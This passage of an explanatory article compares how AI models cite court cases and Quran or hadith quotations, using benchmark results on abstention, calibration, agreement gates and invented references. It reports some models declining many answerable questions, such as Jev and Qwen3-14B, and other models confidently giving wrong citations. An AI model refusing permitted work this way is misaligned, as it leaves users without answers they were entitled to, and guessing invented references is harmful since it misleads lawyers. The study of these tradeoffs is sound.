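Case citations may be less well stored than these facts, because many court opinions are far more obscure than Wikipedia, a common source of training text. Models can also have trouble with the numbers themselves. Calderon and colleagues found that models recognized answers about equally well in both directions when choosing from a list. But on the multiple-choice Quran test, DeepSeek v3.2 was much better at identifying a verse's sura than at matching a number to its verse.

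The same method would work for case law. Researchers could give a model a paragraph from a later opinion, stop just before the volume and page, and see whether it completes the citation. They could then give it only the case name and ask for the citation. If the model succeeded only with the paragraph, it had stored the citation but could not recall it on request.

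## Declining to cite when the right source is missing

A model that hasn't stored a reference, or can't recall it, can still avoid an error by not citing anything. The same is true when a search returns only passages similar to the right one. It is hard to decline in these cases without also withholding references the model knows.

### Five holdings, none of them right

Judges often follow a citation with a note in parentheses that states the cited case's holding. In CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 test questions made from American court opinions, a model must choose the removed note from five candidates. The four wrong candidates are real, similarly worded holdings from other cases.

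In October 2026 Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings is right. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. In one of these questions, a court cites *In re Bernal*, 207 F.3d 595, while refusing to introduce a remedy that looks better only in hindsight. The substitute holding is about people who pursue a remedy too late. All six generative models in the test chose it, though it is on the right subject but from the wrong case.

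The other four were decision models, a type that the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 with a model called Jev. They are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The last column of the table, calculated from Demir's percentages, shows how often each model was right when it answered "none".

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Answered "none" when the right one was listed | "None" answers that were right |
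|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 55% |
| d1-ultra | decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 74% |
| pplx-decider | decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | 87% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | generative | 61.6% | 7.0% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | generative | 65.1% | 7.7% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna | generative | 67.1% | 2.8% | 84% |
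| Claude Haiku 5.5 | generative | 81.1% | 2.6% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | 76% |

When the right holding was missing, Jev picked a wrong one least often, but nearly half of its "none" answers were mistakes. Gemini was wrong only slightly more often and declined far fewer questions it could have answered. When the right holding was on the list, Jev chose a wrong one about 13% of the time, compared with 10% for Gemini.

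All of these models are small or inexpensive, and the generative ones that can reason ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The strongest models of December 2026 may do better. The test also covers only one way that authority can be missing. In practice, a later court may have overruled the case, or the right case may come from another jurisdiction.

Some of the models clearly had prior knowledge of the cases. On 406 questions, Demir showed them only the citation and the five candidate holdings, including the correct one. Gemini chose correctly 74% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 35%, compared with 20% for random guessing. But replacing every case name and citation in the full passage with a fictitious one lowered Gemini's accuracy by only about three percentage points, so it could usually work out the answer from the passage alone.

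### What a probability adds

A decision model lets a lawyer choose how cautious to be, which a generative model that answers "C" does not. For example, the lawyer can treat any answer as "none" if the probability of "none" is above 20%. A lower threshold catches more cases where the right holding is missing, but also rejects more correct holdings.

How good this trade can be depends on how well the model's probabilities separate questions where the holding is missing from questions where it is present. AUROC measures this as the chance that the model gives "none" a higher probability on a random question of the first kind than on a random question of the second. A model that can't tell them apart has an AUROC of 50%. AUROC was 89% for pplx-decider, 86% for d1-ultra, 78% for Jev and 73% for GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

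Jev therefore answers "none" more readily than pplx-decider but is worse at distinguishing missing holdings from answerable questions. Demir lowered pplx-decider's threshold until it wrongly declined 4.2% of answerable questions, the same share as Gemini. It then recognized 57.7% of the missing holdings, up from 43.5%, compared with 62.2% for Gemini. None of the four decision models beat Gemini at that rate of wrongly declined questions, although pplx-decider cost about 1/55 as much.

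Asking a generative model for its confidence works less well. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. When the right holding was missing and it picked another anyway, its confidence averaged 91%. Its calibration error was 29 points, compared with 7 and 8 for two decision models on the same questions. Rejecting every answer below 90% confidence still cut the wrong picks about as much as adding a decision model did, but finding that cutoff required questions with known answers.

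Training an ordinary model can also make it calibrated. Demir used Qwen3-8B, which is small enough for a law firm to run on its own computer, and read its probabilities for the option letters.

| Qwen3-8B | Wrong pick when none was right | Wrongly answered "none" | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.8% | 58.1% | 66% | 50.4 points |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 31.2% | 24.6% | 78% | 2.5 points |
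| Trained on correct answers | 38.1% | 7.2% | 89% | 2.3 points |

Before training, this model had a lower wrong-pick rate than Jev, but only because it rejected most questions of either kind. After 90 minutes of training on 10,000 questions with correct answers, it separated the two kinds as well as pplx-decider. The advantage of decision models in this test thus seems to come mostly from their usable probabilities, which an ordinary model can also provide after training on the task. A firm would have to repeat the training for other tasks, and a model trained on CaseHOLD may be poorly calibrated on real briefs.

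### A second opinion and its price

Demir also tests an agreement gate, which accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gives the same one and sends every disagreement to a person. On the 3,720 questions not used to tune thresholds, the gate cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%, but it raised unnecessary reviews, in which a person checks a question even though the right holding was on the list, from 3.0% to 12.7%.

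Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir calls this ratio k and scores each policy by its total cost:

cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

Per 100 questions, the penalty is 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 for the gate. At k = 1, Gemini alone has a penalty of 21.4, compared with 22.1 for the gate. At k = 10, the penalties are 187 and about 107. The gate has the lower penalty once k exceeds about 1.1.

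The formula also applies to having a person review every question without a model. Assuming the person makes no mistakes, this would produce no wrong citations, but about 69 of every 100 reviews would be unnecessary because the right holding is on the list.

| Policy | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21.4 | 187.0 |
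| Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22.1 | 106.7 |
| A person checks everything | 0 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 |

The gate is the best of these three only when k is between about 1.1 and 6. Above that, checking everything by hand is better. Demir's thresholds can be stricter than the gate, and at k = 10 the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and left about 2% or fewer wrong citations. The models therefore save little work on questions like these for a lawyer who considers a false citation ten times as bad as a wasted lookup.

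The count of reviews also understates the work left for people. When the right holding is missing, Demir counts a flag as a correct answer, but someone still has to find the right case. With those flags included, the gate would send at least 35% of all questions to a person, compared with about 22% for Gemini alone.

Nobody has measured k for legal research, and Demir's values are only illustrations. A person filing a first motion without a lawyer would probably choose a different k than a firm filing an appeal.

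### Seven runs on one Quran or hadith quotation

Rushdi and colleagues also use disagreement to decide when to abstain on Quran and hadith quotations, but they compare seven runs instead of two. The runs come from several model families, and some are outputs that other teams had already published. A program finds the most common answer and calculates the share of runs that differ from it. If five of the seven agree, the disagreement is 2/7, or 29%. If the disagreement is above a chosen threshold, the program gives no answer.

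Using models from different families matters because one model can repeat the same mistake, as GPT-4 did when it kept naming the same wrong justice. But models trained on the same web pages can still share an error, such as a popular misquotation of a hadith.

The team tested the method on the development set for IslamicEval's task of correcting wrong quotations or marking them as uncorrectable. Accuracy passed the leaderboard score when the program abstained on 14% of the quotations. When it abstained on 44%, it got 94% of the rest right, which is about 53 right and 3 wrong answers per 100 quotations. The winner of the 2025 competition had to answer everything and got 68 right and 32 wrong per 100 in the final test. The comparison is rough because the two sets of quotations differ, but it suggests that the method gives about 29 fewer wrong answers and 15 fewer correct ones per 100 quotations.

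Some of those 53 may also be easy. About two-thirds of the errors in the final test were uncorrectable, and models can more easily agree on "uncorrectable" than on the exact wording of a verse. If the development set has a similar mix, a program could reach 94% by rejecting inventions and abstaining on nearly every quotation that needs a real correction.

### How the risk bound works

An observed accuracy of 94% may be partly luck. Rushdi and colleagues therefore calculated an upper limit on the true error rate, using part of a 60/40 split of the data to choose the threshold. With invented numbers, the calculation goes like this:

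1. At one threshold, the program answers 100 quotations in the calibration data and gets 6 wrong.
2. If the true error rate were 11.5%, a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. We can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 11.5%. Statisticians call this a Clopper–Pearson bound.
3. The researchers try four thresholds, and one of them could look good by chance. They therefore allow each threshold a quarter of the 5%, which raises the limit to about 13.6%. This correction is called a union bound.
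4. They choose the threshold that withholds the fewest answers while keeping the limit below the error rate they are willing to accept.

A small development set makes the limit loose. With 60 errors in 1,000 answers, the observed accuracy would still be 94%, but the limit after the same correction would be about 8% instead of 13.6%. Abstaining shrinks the sample further, because only the remaining answers count towards the limit.

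The bound also assumes that new quotations resemble the ones in the calibration data. A newer model may make different errors, and users may ask about less familiar hadiths. The team could not check its method on the competition's final test because the answers are not public, so the leaderboard scores are only a reference point.

### Asking who wrote it

Disagreement can expose an invented reference even when only one model is available. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had six models name works on 200 computer science topics, collecting 1,000 titles from each model. They counted a title as invented if a web search for its exact words found nothing. By that rule, 47% of GPT-4's titles and 60% of ChatGPT's were invented.

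The researchers then asked each model about the titles it had generated, both directly and indirectly. They asked directly ten times whether the work exists and counted the yes answers. They also asked in three separate sessions who wrote it, and had the same model compare the lists of names. A model that has learned about a work should name the same authors each time, but one that has made up the title will probably give different ones.

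For GPT-4, the indirect method had an AUROC of 88%, and the best direct question had 89%. The indirect method worked better than direct questions for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two methods gave the best results. Neither method worked well on the smallest Llama 2 model.

The check fails when a title suggests an author. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also reject a real work if the model remembers the title but not the authors.

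Later evidence suggests that this second problem is common. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models named a real paper in more than 40% of responses but often failed to name the right authors. A check based on authors would discard many of these papers, although a database could easily supply the missing names.

Another approach is to repeat a prompt and see whether the model gives the same reference again. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields, ran each prompt three times, and looked up the results in three databases. The share of invented references ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

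| Filter | References that were real |
|---|---|
| The same model gave it in at least two of three runs | 88.9% |
| At least three models gave it | 95.6% |

Even the stricter of these simple filters lets through about one false reference in 23. The filters also work better for famous papers. The real references in Naser's collection were mostly heavily cited papers, which several models are likely to remember, while a real but obscure paper may appear only once. Naser also trained a small program to detect invented references from their text alone. Its AUROC was 83% on models it had not seen in training, so it is possible to detect some invented references without asking about their authors.

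For court cases, comparing volume and page numbers would be better than comparing justices' names, since wrong guesses at a name match more often. But a match never proves that a citation is correct, and looking the case up in a database takes less work and is more reliable when the case is there.

### How much the newest models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing across many subjects. Its original test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions with short answers. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. Law is one of the six areas, and its questions can depend on particular statutory sections or ask for a specific case, such as a 2020 Privy Council decision on damages for breach of contract.

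The test uses two main scores besides accuracy:

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The net score gives a wrong answer the same weight as a right one, which corresponds to a 50% confidence threshold in the grading scheme of Kalai and colleagues. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right. It measures how often the model guesses wrong when it doesn't have the full answer, so a rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of all its answers are false.

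In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39% each, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, and Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that it also led in law.

Scores are much higher now. A version introduced in October 2026 has 3,000 questions, and according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, at 68%. The published scores make it possible to estimate how two of these models handled 100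 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | about 5 | about 37 | 11% |

Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it usually guesses when it doesn't have the answer, and it gives about 17 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for someone brainstorming search terms, but it is unlikely to be true for someone writing a brief without checking it.

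Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It may have been able to answer some of the questions it declined, but we can't tell how many from the scores.

Developers can also change how often a model guesses. VentureBeat reported hallucination rates of 88% and 85% for Google's models on the earlier version of the test, compared with 11% and 4% for these two Gemini 4 models. The questions have changed, but probably not enough to explain such a large drop.

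These results combine all six areas. The current law scores are normalized against the other models, so they show which model leads in law but not how often a model guesses on legal questions. The test also doesn't ask models to support their answers with citations, so a low hallucination rate is only indirect evidence that a model would decline to cite a case it can't remember.

### How many good answers to give up

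Knowing more does not make a model better at declining. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Islamic law and found that GPT-4o was the most accurate, but Gemini and Fanar were better at abstaining. In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained slightly more than other models, but still on only 3.66% of the questions. Telling a model not to guess can make it abstain more often, as it did for two of the three small models tested on case citations. But a model can also decline too often. On IslamicFaithQA, Qwen3-14B was fairly reliable when it answered but left more than three-quarters of the questions unanswered.

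How much caution makes sense also depends on how often the right source is missing. It was missing in 31% of Demir's questions. If a good search tool missed it only 5% of the time, 1,000 questions would include 50 with no right holding. At the rates in Demir's test, three of the models would perform as follows:

| Model | Missing holdings recognized, of 50 | Good questions declined, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
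| Jev | 35 | 249 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 40 |
| pplx-decider | 22 | 17 |

Jev would recognize four more missing holdings than Gemini but decline 209 more questions that have a right answer on the list. Few lawyers would accept that tradeoff, and many would probably start ignoring the warnings. pplx-decider would decline the fewest of these answerable questions but miss more than half of the missing holdings. Its threshold could be lower for an appeal brief than for a first look at a legal question.

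An unnecessary refusal does less harm if the system then does something useful. It can show the stored text for a Bible verse or a section of the US Code, or start a search for an obscure court appeal. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with less knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit such systems, because they can pass on the questions they can't answer. Their example was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate. If the search finds only similar cases, however, the model again has to detect that none of them is right.
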